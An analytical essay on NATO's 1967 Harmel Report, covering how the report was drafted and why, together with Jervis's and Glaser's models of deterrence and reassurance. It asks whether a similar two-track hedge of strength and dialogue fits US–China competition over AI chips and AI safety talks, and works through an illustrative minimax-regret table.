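# The 1967 Harmel Report's Deterrence and Détente as a Hedge in US–China AI Competition

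## What did the Harmel Report say, and why compare it with AI policy?

The Harmel Report, formally *The Future Tasks of the Alliance*, is a seventeen-paragraph policy statement that the foreign ministers of NATO's fifteen member countries approved in Brussels on 14 December 1967. It is named after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who had proposed it a year earlier. The report committed the alliance to keeping enough military strength to deter a Soviet attack while seeking better relations with the Soviet Union. At first glance, current US policy toward China on artificial intelligence (AI) looks similar, because the United States restricts China's access to the advanced computer chips on which AI depends while holding talks with Beijing about the technology's dangers.

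### The crisis of 1966–67

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) grew out of a treaty that the United States, Canada and ten West European states signed in Washington in April 1949. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. NATO faced the Soviet Union and its East European allies in the Warsaw Pact, and the line between the two blocs ran through Germany. Over the years the NATO governments had also built an "integrated" military structure, which the treaty did not require, with common headquarters and commanders to whom they assigned their forces in peacetime.

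France left this structure while staying in the treaty. On 7 March 1966, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, wrote in *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* that the military arrangements were no longer justified because the world had changed since 1949. France would withdraw from the integrated commands and recover full sovereignty over its territory, which meant that allied troops and headquarters had to leave. De Gaulle also promised that France would fight beside its allies if one of them suffered unprovoked aggression. Lyndon Johnson replied the same evening that the step raised "grave questions" about how the alliance's benefits related to its responsibilities.

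The timing made matters worse because Article 13 of the treaty allowed any member to leave, on one year's notice, once the treaty had been in force for twenty years, which would be in 1969. Some people feared that NATO would then cease to exist. NATO's *Harmel Report*, the organisation's own account of the episode, calls those fears "unjustified". This is plainly right in law, since Article 13 let individual members leave while the treaty stayed in force for the rest. De Gaulle had also written that France would still be a party in 1969 and afterwards, unless East–West relations changed fundamentally.

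A deeper problem was doubt about the alliance's purpose. Macintyre notes in *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report* that people in the member countries had begun to question NATO's usefulness. The historian Lawrence Kaplan traces the doubt partly to success. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended with the Soviet Union withdrawing its missiles, many European governments assumed that the Soviet bloc was moving towards normal, if often hostile, relations with the West. De Gaulle went further and treated military confrontation as over. Most of the allies had also turned against the American war in Vietnam, largely because they thought it was drawing troops and money away from Europe. NATO needed a new explanation of its purpose, because the United States was focused elsewhere and many voters believed the Soviet danger was receding.

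Harmel asked for a study of the alliance on 16 December 1966. Four groups of officials and outside experts worked on it through the spring and summer of 1967, and NATO's staff condensed the results. The groups argued a good deal, with the British hopeful about Moscow and the West Germans sceptical. The political scientist Helga Haftendorn sees the report as both a reaction to the French withdrawal and an attempt to adapt the alliance to an East–West thaw that had already begun. Jamie Shea, a NATO official writing for the Atlantic Council around the report's fiftieth anniversary, credits it with saving the alliance. That is probably too strong, since neither the law nor de Gaulle's own letter threatened the treaty much. But the governments did need a purpose they could defend in public, and the Harmel Report, unlike most of NATO's strategy papers, was a public document.

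The same month, NATO adopted a new classified strategy, "flexible response". It gave commanders a range of responses to a Soviet attack, whereas the old doctrine of massive retaliation had relied on using nuclear weapons early. So "military strength" had a specific meaning in December 1967, even though the public report contains almost nothing about weapons.

### What the ministers wrote

Paragraph 5 contains most of the policy. In it, the ministers defined the alliance's first function as maintaining "adequate military strength and political solidarity" to deter aggression, and defending its members if deterrence failed. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. An army able to halt an invasion reduces the expected gain, and a threat of nuclear retaliation increases the expected loss.

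The second function was to work towards "a more stable relationship" with the East, so that the two sides could settle the political disputes underlying the military one. The ministers called the means détente, the deliberate relaxation of tension between rivals through talks, agreements and contacts. The report's most quoted sentence follows: "Military security and a policy of détente are not contradictory but complementary."

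The report makes détente depend on defence. The allies would keep enough forces to assure a balance with the Soviet side, the balance would create a climate of stability and confidence, and "in this climate" the alliance could pursue its second function. Collective defence was "the necessary condition" for relaxing tensions. Shea explains that governments that feel secure can negotiate with more confidence. The report does not make the reverse claim, that strength depends on détente. *Useful Principles*, a German commentary published in the Berlin Policy Journal half a century later, argues that without credible efforts to reduce tension, the political will to pay for defence might have weakened. That argument is reasonable, and in a democracy it may be the stronger half of the case.

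They also asked for a "balance of forces", which is a more modest aim than superiority.

Paragraph 7 deals with the allies' relations among themselves. As sovereign states, they did not have to submit their policies to a collective decision, a concession that mattered to France. Each should work for better relations with the East, but détente "must not be allowed to split the Alliance". This was a real danger in 1967. According to the same German commentary, the Bonn government worried that the other Western powers might accept a permanently divided Germany in a settlement with the Warsaw Pact. The ministers proposed only earlier and franker consultation, hoping this would keep the allies on "parallel courses".

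The ministers judged the Soviet Union cautiously. They left open the possibility that it might become peaceful, but did not describe it as peaceful already. In paragraph 8 they wrote that Soviet and East European policy "gives ground for hope that those governments may eventually come to recognise" the advantages of working towards a peaceful settlement. In paragraph 4 they wrote that the Soviet doctrine of "peaceful co-existence" had changed the nature of the confrontation "but not the basic problems".

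In paragraph 9, the ministers wrote that "the relaxation of tensions is not the final goal" but part of a long process leading to a European settlement. The alliance's ultimate purpose was a just and lasting peace with security guarantees, so détente with Moscow that left Germany divided would not have counted as success.

The Harmel Report committed the allies to little on arms control. In paragraph 13, they said they were studying disarmament and practical arms control measures, including balanced force reductions, and would intensify these studies, but they made no offer to Moscow. In paragraph 5, they even conceded that instability and uncertainty still ruled out a balanced reduction of forces.

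Despite its later reputation, the Harmel Report leaves a lot open. It has no figure for how much strength is adequate and no test for whether détente is failing. If the Soviet Union took the benefits of relaxation and kept arming, the only instruction in the text is to continue both deterrence and détente.

### Two kinds of rival

The uncertainty in paragraph 8 can be described as uncertainty about which of two types of rival one faces. An expansionist rival would exploit the other side's restraint for its own gain. A security-seeking rival arms mainly from fear and would accept mutual restraint if it felt safe. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both build weapons and say they are for defence.

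Deterrence works against an expansionist rival, whereas concessions may only invite more demands. A security-seeking rival responds to reassurance, which the Toda Peace Institute defines as lowering the risk of war by signalling benign intentions and encouraging restraint in return. Building up arms against such a rival may frighten it into doing the same. A government hedges when it picks a policy because it does tolerably well against both kinds of rival, even if some other policy would do better against either one alone.

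The ministers' policy of keeping up strength while pursuing détente had two tracks. NATO and many historians call it "dual-track", but they also use that label for the alliance's narrower decision in 1979 to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks to limit them. Here, "two-track policy" means the general approach of 1967, and "1979 missile decision" means the later one. The word "hedge" does not appear in the Harmel Report, and it would take archival research to establish whether its drafters thought in those terms.

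### The competition over AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In the governance literature, the term often also implies possible danger. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes frontier AI as highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recounts how Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw that could have let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Such a model can help defenders repair systems and help intelligence services break into them.

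Building and running these models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. According to Ferguson, factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most sophisticated ones, and China cannot obtain the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML. The US government can therefore withhold chips more easily than software or talent.

Both governments regard AI as strategic and have said so for years. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". Colin Kahl's Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, summarizes the plan's premise as the belief that whichever country dominates AI will reap overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. A year later Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period", which Greminger (2026) quotes with alarm in *America and China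 can be allies against AI catastrophe*. Xi Jinping told a study session in October 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Robinson (2025), of the American Foreign Policy Council, adds that the Chinese Communist Party considers AI important to future military and economic competition, above all with the United States, and that Xi wants China to rely less on foreign technology.

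Unlike a missile, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for the competition as a whole for this reason.

The comparison with 1967 rests on two strands of American policy, chip export controls and talks. The export controls are US rules that forbid supplying China with advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, or require a licence to do so. The talks produced an agreement in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) treats that agreement as a starting point for further cooperation. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow,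 2026). In September 2026, just before a Trump–Xi summit in Washington, American officials announced plans for an incident channel, a direct US–China line for warnings about serious AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The US pursued both restriction and dialogue in the same week of November 2026. On Monday the 16th, the Commerce Department announced tighter rules, including a licence requirement for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry condemned the rules the next day, hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen to meet Xi, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). An AI safety dialogue was scheduled for the same week. A few days earlier, MacCarthy (2026) had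 predicted in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the dialogue would survive the growing pressure for tighter controls.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has come close to the Harmel Report's pairing of strength and diplomacy. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he describes working to keep the American lead in AI, then argues that diplomacy is essential "precisely because of this intense competition". NATO's ministers reasoned in 1967 that strength made détente possible, whereas Sullivan favors talks because he sees the race itself as dangerous.

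Other parts of the comparison fit less well. The ministers of 1967 wanted a balance of forces, while the Trump administration's stated aim is dominance. The ministers also included their own military strength among the things to negotiate eventually. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip controls out of the talks when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026. NATO's two tracks came from one text that fifteen governments had argued over line by line. The American pairing of chip controls with talks may be less deliberate, since the Commerce Department writes the chip rules and the Treasury Secretary proposed the alert system.

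### Has anyone made this comparison before?

No published work seems to apply the Harmel Report to AI, so there is no earlier defence of the comparison to draw on. Modern writers who revive the report are concerned with Russia. The German commentary on the "Harmel method" discusses NATO's response to the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and so does a paper by Tobias Aust that the NATO Defense College announced in its *New Research Division Publication* (2018).

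Writers on AI have drawn on other parts of the Cold War. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear age, whose precedents include the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, mutual assured destruction and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, some American analysts who are hawkish on China but worried about AI also cite the arms control treaties with Moscow as proof that rivals can make such deals without a general reconciliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is closer to the Harmel Report, since it recommends combining deterrence with cooperation instead of racing towards human-level AI. But in that paper states deter each other from building the most advanced systems by threatening to sabotage them, whereas NATO was trying to deter an attack.

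Ferguson makes the argument closest to this one. He calls for "a new détente based on AI arms control" between the United States and China, but he never mentions Harmel and focuses almost wholly on the second track, détente. He argues that the American lead is dangerous because Beijing has rational grounds to fear what Washington might do with it, and he urges the United States to restrain itself. He also argues that China needs to discuss limits now because it is behind.

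In a 2026 essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg agree that China is behind in several critical areas and wants arms control on AI. They conclude that Beijing intends to cheat, counting on the United States to obey the rules while the Communist Party ensures that China does not.

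## Was the report written as a hedge against misreading Moscow?

Ferguson believes that Beijing has reason to fear American power, while Dodge and Hochberg believe that Beijing intends to cheat. NATO's governments were about as divided over Moscow in 1967. If the Harmel Report was designed for that kind of doubt, others could reuse its reasoning. Doubt about Soviet aims played some part, but most of the evidence points to other motives.

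### The four sub-groups

In February 1967 NATO's governing council set up a Special Group of government representatives, chaired by the alliance's Secretary General, the Italian diplomat Manlio Brosio. The group divided its work among four sub-groups. Each had one or two rapporteurs, who led the discussion and wrote a report that bound no government. The CIA complained in *The Harmel Study* (1967), a secret memorandum finished a week before ministers approved the final text, that this arrangement had produced "some very subjective reports". In June 1968 the British government refused a member of parliament's request to publish the reports because they were confidential, according to Hansard (1968). They stayed secret for years, but NATO has since released them online.

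Adam Watson of the British Foreign Office and Klaus Schütz of the West German foreign ministry shared responsibility for the sub-group on East–West relations, because the Scandinavian governments had objected to a West German doing the job alone. The sub-group asked what Moscow wanted. Its papers, listed in NATO's *Future Tasks of the Alliance*, include a questionnaire on Soviet foreign policy from April, a paper on the same subject from Brosio's office in May, and written comments from the Danes and the Dutch in June. The American members drew up scenarios for the alliance's political aims.

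By the autumn the argument was mostly about Germany and who should negotiate. Norway, Denmark, Britain and Canada wanted NATO itself to develop moves towards a settlement with the Soviet Union. The West Germans, with strong French support, wanted to keep control of their own Eastern policy. Rynning (2017), in *The divide*, which is based partly on NATO's released files, quotes the sub-group's final report, in which Watson and Schütz welcomed "mutually beneficial minor arrangements" with the East but gave priority to deeper co-operation leading to a durable settlement backed by an adequate security system. A government could support both recommendations without deciding what the Soviet leaders wanted.

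Paul-Henri Spaak, a former NATO Secretary General, was much blunter about Soviet aims, although his subject was relations among the allies. He wrote that Communism "has renounced none of its aims" and still hoped to defeat its opponents. He concluded that the allies needed a "common policy". The French objected vehemently, with Danish and Canadian backing, but Spaak refused to change the text.

Foy Kohler, a senior US State Department official, wrote the report on defence. He proposed exploring balanced force reductions with the East and setting up a permanent NATO committee on arms control, which only France opposed. The Norwegians, the Danes and the French still thought he had played down the prospects for détente. Yet NATO traces the description of the policy as a "two-pillar security strategy" to his report, which makes it one of the clearest early statements of the policy of combining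 deterrence with détente.

The last sub-group, led by C.L. Patijn, a Dutch professor of international relations, dealt with the world outside the treaty area and had little to do with Moscow. Patijn wanted the allies to have common policies outside the area too, but at least five governments joined France in objecting.

### What "strength" meant in 1967

Kohler's sub-group quarrelled the least, probably because the fourteen members other than France had already agreed on military matters after the French withdrawal. The result was flexible response, set out in the document MC 14/3.

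The new strategy was meant to replace the threat of massive retaliation, which had become harder to believe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. If the Soviet Union seized a small piece of territory, an American president might have to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war that would destroy the United States. John F. Kennedy's administration had adopted flexible response as American policy in 1961 to give the president other choices.

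MC 14/3 set out three kinds of response:

- In direct defence, NATO's conventional forces would try to stop a conventional attack where it came, most likely in West Germany.
- Deliberate escalation would follow if they were losing, as planners half expected, since Soviet divisions greatly outnumbered NATO's. NATO might open another front, explode a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or make selective nuclear strikes on military targets.
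- A general nuclear response would be an all-out attack on the Soviet bloc.

The first response required large peacetime armies that looked adequate both to Moscow and to the voters who paid for them. According to NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1967), the ministers who approved the Harmel Report also had the Standing Naval Force Atlantic, a permanent allied force, on their agenda.

The strategy did not depend on the answers to the questionnaire about Soviet foreign policy. It set out what NATO would do if attacked, however likely an attack was, so a hopeful government could support it as insurance and a sceptical one as a necessity. That made it a hedge of a sort. But nobody in the Harmel exercise weighed armed strength against détente and then settled on a mixture. According to the CIA, no government questioned that the alliance was still needed as a military deterrent. Governments still had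 to decide whether NATO should add a second purpose.

### How far apart the governments were

After the foreign ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1967, Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, reported on the allies' trust in Moscow in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*. The Scandinavians, Canadians and British were the most hopeful that the Soviets wanted peace, while the Germans, Dutch and Greeks were the most sceptical. Israel had just defeated Soviet-equipped Arab armies, and Cleveland thought the Soviet role in the Middle East had helped to make allies across the range more pessimistic. Ministers who still spoke hopefully about détente now felt obliged to stress the NATO deterrent as well. Even the French, who had officially held that détente made integrated Western forces irrelevant, had begun to praise Western strength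 for encouraging the Soviets to coexist peacefully.

The hopeful ministers trusted Moscow less than before, and they responded by insisting on defence while keeping détente. Their response is some of the best evidence that the governments were hedging. A paper that NATO (1967) circulated among the members came close to stating the reasoning. It advised them to be "realistic about the true aims of the Russians" and prudent about détente, but added that the benefits of more contact with the East would be far from negligible.

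The two men most closely involved, Harmel and Brosio, do not sound uncertain, though. Harmel told the Belgian parliament in June 1966 that détente mattered even more than defence and was "the only really solid element of security", according to *In Memoriam Pierre Harmel (1911-2009)* (Coolsaet, 2009). He later tried to link Soviet demands for recognition of Europe's borders to Western demands for arms control, an approach Coolsaet describes as answering the main source of Soviet insecurity. So Harmel seems to have thought the Soviet Union was a security-seeking rival. He regarded the European security conference that Moscow proposed as a positive objective, but Brosio, who chaired the study, described the proposal as possibly the "most perfect political instrument" for establishing Soviet hegemony.

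A committee whose members are confident of opposite things can end up with the policy that one undecided person would have chosen. Something like this probably happened in 1967, when the alliance as a whole hedged while several of the people in it were bargaining for the half they believed in, either deterrence or détente.

American motives were different. Kaplan finds that US policymakers did not think the Cold War had changed enough for détente to rank equally with defence. They went along partly because they hoped the Europeans and the Soviets would help them out of Vietnam. In September 1967 Secretary of State Dean Rusk set out what Washington wanted from the study in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1967). He asked for a "careful balance between detente and deterrence", but he was thinking about presentation at least as much as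 about the Soviet Union. He also asked for at least one clearly defined new proposal from every sub-group. He wrote that these proposals would have the greatest effect on public opinion and would accompany "relatively undramatic" points about Western strength.

### How everyone came to sign

The rapporteurs compared their reports in October at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Robert Bowie of the State Department and a Belgian colleague condensed them into sixteen pages, apparently leaving out the most contentious phrases. Two weeks later the French representative, Roger Seydoux, called the summary "absolutely unacceptable even as a point of departure for discussion" and complained that the idea of a common NATO policy appeared on almost every page. In November the West Germans negotiated a short compromise with the French, but Seydoux cancelled it on the morning of the meeting, after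 de Gaulle had discussed it with his foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville.

The Belgians then found a formula the French could accept, under which the alliance would strengthen its cohesion without controlling national policy. On 22 November the Special Group spent twelve hours turning a draft by Brosio into a report for the ministers. The report still contained alternative wordings on Soviet military strength, whether contacts with the East should be bilateral or multilateral, and how far the allies should harmonise their policies. The CIA noted that, with one exception, these disputes set France against the other fourteen members.

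The text that NATO published in December shows how the ministers settled their differences. It mentions a "balance of forces" but not Soviet military strength. The ministers wrote that contacts with the East were mainly bilateral, although certain subjects by their nature required a multilateral solution. They replaced Spaak's "common policy" with the weaker "parallel courses". In November the fourteen had wanted to write that the way to peace was "not to dissolve existing groupings but to use them constructively", an obvious attack on de Gaulle's hope of moving beyond the two blocs. The ministers kept the point about using the alliance constructively but removed the reference to dissolving it.

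The Harmel Report handled Soviet intentions the same way. Both optimists and sceptics could sign the sentence about "ground for hope" because it mentioned hope but committed them only to the view that Moscow "may eventually" see the advantages of a settlement.

Rynning thinks France and West Germany signed because they had no good alternatives left. France could hardly oppose détente after doing so much to promote it, and West Germany needed a solid alliance behind any opening to the East. France was also becoming isolated, and the other governments had hinted that they might move the work to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where it had no seat.

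### Four explanations of the motive

The best-supported explanation is that the report was meant to hold the alliance together and justify it to voters. In *Détente versus Alliance*, Bozo (1998) calls the political side of the mid-1960s crisis a "crisis of legitimacy", and the CIA's account from the time supports this view. Many governments felt that young people in particular did not understand the need for a deterrent, so these governments looked to the management of détente for a second rationale. The CIA wrote that the exercise was meant to reaffirm the alliance's relevance "in order to resell it to European electorates".

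The report may also have been a way to contain de Gaulle's separate diplomacy with Moscow. Kaplan calls it NATO's response to the Gaullist challenge, and Rynning argues that Washington needed to prove NATO's political relevance against French policy. According to Cleveland, one of the study's working assumptions was that détente could not safely be left "to individual Western initiatives and Soviet divisive tactics". But the containment was fairly weak, since paragraph 7 left every ally free to make its own policy. Harmel wanted that freedom. Coolsaet shows that he borrowed from de Gaulle both the goal of a reunited Europe and the idea that small countries should take their own initiatives in the East. Coolsaet also names Couve de Murville as one of the report's main authors. That is hard to reconcile with the CIA's description of him threatening a "showdown" over the report, unless he shaped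 the text mainly by objecting to it.

A third explanation is that the report served as cover for West Germany's opening to the East, or Ostpolitik. Macintyre finds that Bonn valued the exercise as a chance to reinforce that policy and to keep the German problem central to any European settlement. This fits Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, who told the Luxembourg meeting that his government would persist in gradual rapprochement, better than it fits the chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger. According to Rynning, Kiesinger saw détente as the quality of a new European order that NATO should hold out for, and his government accepted the idea of an East–West conference only at the very end. During the Luxembourg meeting, he turned down an invitation from East Germany's premier to hold talks in East Berlin. Bonn was protecting its options in 1967, and the treaties that make the report look like preparation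 for Ostpolitik came later, under Brandt.

Hedging is only one of these competing explanations for the report. It is compatible with Haftendorn's point about the East–West thaw, because a government adapting to a thaw has to consider that it may not last. In *Transforming NATO in the Cold War*, Wenger, Nuenlist and Locher put more weight on the allies' debate about what political order should replace the division of Europe. On their account, Soviet intentions were only part of that debate.

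Later writers have made the policy look more deliberate than it was. An article in the Berlin Policy Journal describes the report as having "envisioned a method", and Bozo, who acknowledges using hindsight, judges its importance by NATO's survival after the Soviet threat had gone. Both may be right about the consequences, but shortly after the ministers approved the text, Brosio judged that it contained "nothing spectacular" and "nothing unforeseen".

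The caution about Soviet aims dates from 1967, as does the decision to pursue both deterrence and détente while the allies disagreed about them. The idea that the report offered a general method for dealing with a rival whose intentions are unclear is mostly hindsight. If the drafters had intended such a method, they would probably have included a way to check which kind of rival they faced. Watson and Schütz's sub-group had asked about Soviet intentions in the spring, but putting a test in the final text would have required the Danes and the Greeks to agree on what counted as good Soviet behaviour.

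## Why might two tracks protect against misreading a rival?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that often no single policy suits every rival, because a policy that keeps the peace with one kind can lead to war with another. This is why the disagreement among NATO's ministers about Moscow mattered.

### Trusting too much and threatening too much

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two ways such wars start, which scholars now often call the deterrence model and the spiral model. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 handout for a course on American foreign policy, sets out the steps of each.

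In the deterrence model, a government mistakenly trusts an expansionist rival and offers concessions, expecting them to satisfy it. The rival concludes that its threats produced the concessions, so it makes more demands, backed by more threats. When the government finally stands firm, the rival no longer takes its warnings seriously and may push far enough to start a war. The remedy in this model is to stand firm from the beginning.

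In the spiral model, a government mistakenly threatens a rival that seeks security, expecting its behaviour to improve. The rival instead becomes frightened or angry, and widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first government decides that it was too mild and presses harder. Two states with only minor differences can come close to war this way, and the remedy is conciliation.

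According to the handout, threats and inducements sometimes both work and sometimes both fail. In either case, a government can misjudge its rival without much harm. Judging the rival correctly is crucial when one approach would succeed and the other would make things worse.

Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why governments find the judgement so hard. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Leaders tend to overlook this in their own case. They know their weapons are for defence, assume the rival knows it too, and so take the rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. Jervis cites NATO's founding treaty, for example. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".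 By that reasoning, a Soviet protest could only be evidence of Soviet aggression, even if it came from fear.

Leaders who understand the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake. Jervis writes that the British were predisposed to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. They adopted a policy that would have suited a Germany that sought security, and it "helped destroy Europe". By contrast, after 1918 France had kept a larger army than Britain and moved quickly against German assertiveness, which Jervis thinks may have caused unnecessary hostility in the 1920s.

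Interwar Germany also shows that a government's correct reading of its rival can be out of date ten years later. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a rival that is content today may become dissatisfied. This gives a government a reason to keep some strength in reserve even when it does not suspect its rival.

### Choosing a policy for an unknown rival

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, reworks Jervis's two models. He distinguishes "greedy" states, which want to expand for reasons other than safety, from states that are not greedy, and treats insecurity separately. A rival can therefore be both greedy and insecure, a case that neither model covers. In the deterrence model, for instance, the rival feels safe and understands that the defender means no harm, so the defender can threaten it without worrying about frightening it.

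An insecure, greedy rival may exploit concessions and also react badly to threats. Glaser notes that a government facing such a rival can arrive at the same policy as one that is unsure which of the two models applies. An official who felt certain that the Soviet leaders were both ambitious and afraid could therefore have supported the Harmel Report's combination of strength and reassurance for that reason alone.

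Glaser does not recommend the mixture in every case. If a rival's misperceptions are so severe that war is unavoidable, he writes, a government should give priority to preparing to fight. He also distinguishes between kinds of forces, because offensive ones generally make a rival more insecure than defensive ones do. More than thirty years later, in *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) described the standard prescription for a greedy rival as strengthening one's military advantages, communicating resolve, and using economic and political measures to weaken the rival. Applying that prescription to a rival that is insecure but not greedy could easily start a spiral.

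Jervis's work suggests why détente might depend on defence, as the Harmel Report held. He argues that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being cheated have time to see how a rival behaves. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor reveal itself before acting because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it had to react to small disturbances, and often threatened others when it did. A good defence gives a vulnerable state more time to judge a rival before reacting.

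This works only up to a point, because a state that becomes safe by becoming much more powerful than its neighbours gives them a new reason to arm. Jervis thinks a state is best placed when it would lose little if others cheated but a great deal if cooperation collapsed. That position is closer to the Harmel Report's "balance of forces" than to superiority.

### A worked example

A small table makes the logic of hedging easier to check. The scores are illustrative and do not measure anything that happened in the Cold War. Higher scores are better.

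| Policy | Score against an expansionist rival | Score against a security-seeking rival | Regret if the rival is expansionist | Regret if the rival is security-seeking | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength alone | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Détente alone | 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Both tracks | 60 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Both tracks, if they interfere | 35 | 25 | 35 | 75 | 75 |

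Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved, given the rival's true type. Setting aside the last row for now, the best score against an expansionist rival is 70, from strength alone, so pursuing both tracks leaves a regret of 10. Against a security-seeking rival, the best score is 100, from détente alone, and pursuing both tracks leaves a regret of 20.

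Under the minimax regret rule, a government picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning how far it could fall short of the best policy for the rival's actual type. Either track alone could fall 70 points short, while both together could fall at most 20 short. A government following the rule therefore picks both tracks, even though they would never be the best policy if it knew the rival's type.

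Minimax regret needs no estimate of how likely each type is. A government that has an estimate can compare expected scores instead. If *p* is the probability that the rival is expansionist, the expected scores are:

- strength alone: 70*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 40*p*
- détente alone: 0*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 100*p*
- both tracks: 60*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 20*p*

Pursuing both tracks works better than détente alone when *p*, the chance that the Soviet Union is expansionist, is above 1/4, and better than strength alone when *p* is below 5/6. A minister who put that chance at 30 per cent and one who put it at 80 per cent would therefore both choose the two-track policy. The Danes and the Greeks could have signed the same report in 1967 for sound reasons, without either persuading the other.

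The result depends on counting a point lost with an expansionist rival the same as a point lost with a security-seeking one. Many hawks would reject that, since the first loss might mean conquest and the second only an expensive arms race. Suppose every point in the expansionist column counts *k* times as much. The largest regret from strength alone is still 70, because it arises in the other column, but pursuing both tracks now risks a regret of 10*k*. Once *k* passes 7, minimax regret favours strength alone. Jervis describes a dispute of this kind over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Russians got the weapon first. People who disagree this much about the stakes will also disagree about hedging, even if they view the rival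 the same way.

Decision theorists object on more technical grounds that regret depends on which options are compared. Suppose there were a fourth policy, an attempt to break the rival outright, that scored 140 against an expansionist rival and 0 against a security-seeking one. The largest regret from both tracks would rise from 20 to 80, because the best score against an expansionist rival would now be 140. Strength alone would then win, because its largest regret would stay at 70. The rule would not select the fourth policy, whose largest regret is 100, but adding it would change the choice between the other policies.

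This is a weakness, and anyone who uses regret to defend a policy should have to justify the list of policies compared. The list should include only policies that a government could carry out, and the NATO allies were not considering an attempt to break the Soviet Union in 1967. Expected scores offer a further check, because adding an option never changes the order of the existing ones. With the fourth policy on the list, pursuing both tracks would still score higher than strength alone up to a probability of 5/6, although the fourth policy would score higher than either once the probability passed 1/2.

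A more practical complaint is that two tracks demand more of a government than one. It has to fund the army and also put political effort, and perhaps concessions, into keeping the talks alive. The table shows how large this extra burden could be. When *p* is 1/2, strength alone and détente alone each have an expected score of 50. Pursuing both tracks can be the best choice at some probability only if its expected score at 1/2 is above 50, which means that its two scores must add up to more than 100. In the table they add up to 140, so the burden could take up to 20 points off each score before the case in expected scores disappeared.

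Minimax regret would select both tracks until the penalty for combining them reached 50 points. But between 20 and 50 points, one of the single tracks would have a higher expected score whatever the probability, which is another reason not to rely on regret alone.

The second track probably costs less than the complaint suggests, because talks are cheap compared with armies, and NATO meant to keep its armies anyway. Jervis also argues that the main harm from reacting quickly and severely to a rival's weapons is the lost benefits of cooperation, along with a greater danger of needless arms races and wars, rather than the money spent on one's own weapons. A government that drops détente to save money may therefore end up losing more than it saves.

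### When one track spoils the other

In the table's last row, the two tracks interfere with each other, and the combined policy scores only 35 against an expansionist rival and 25 against a security-seeking one. Its largest regret becomes 75, the highest of the three policies. Strength alone does better against either rival, so it is a better choice than the combination whatever one believes about the rival.

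The case for hedging therefore depends on neither track undermining the other. The ministers of 1967 assumed this when they called the two complementary. If they were right, the allies could share a policy while disagreeing about Moscow; otherwise, that policy could fail against either kind of rival.

Each track can undermine the other. A security-seeking rival that faces a military build-up may dismiss talks as a trick to slow its defences, while an expansionist rival may take eagerness for talks as a sign that the threats are hollow. Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can misfire when the two sides have different beliefs about how much harm a state can do or how likely it is to do it. A government that alternates between conciliatory and threatening statements may create such a difference.

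The best reply to this worry about mixed signals is that the two messages can be about different things. A government can say that it will resist an attack and that it will match restraint with restraint, and a rival can believe both. Believing both is easier when the government's weapons are plainly meant for defence. Jervis's 1978 article sorts strategic situations into four "worlds" by whether attacking is easier than defending and whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

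In the worst of these worlds, attackers have the advantage, and offensive and defensive forces look alike. Even a state that wants only to keep what it has must buy the weapons an aggressor would buy, and it has a reason to strike first. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this, partly because leaders believed attackers had a big advantage. In such a world, almost any addition to military strength would damage détente, and the last row of the table would be accurate.

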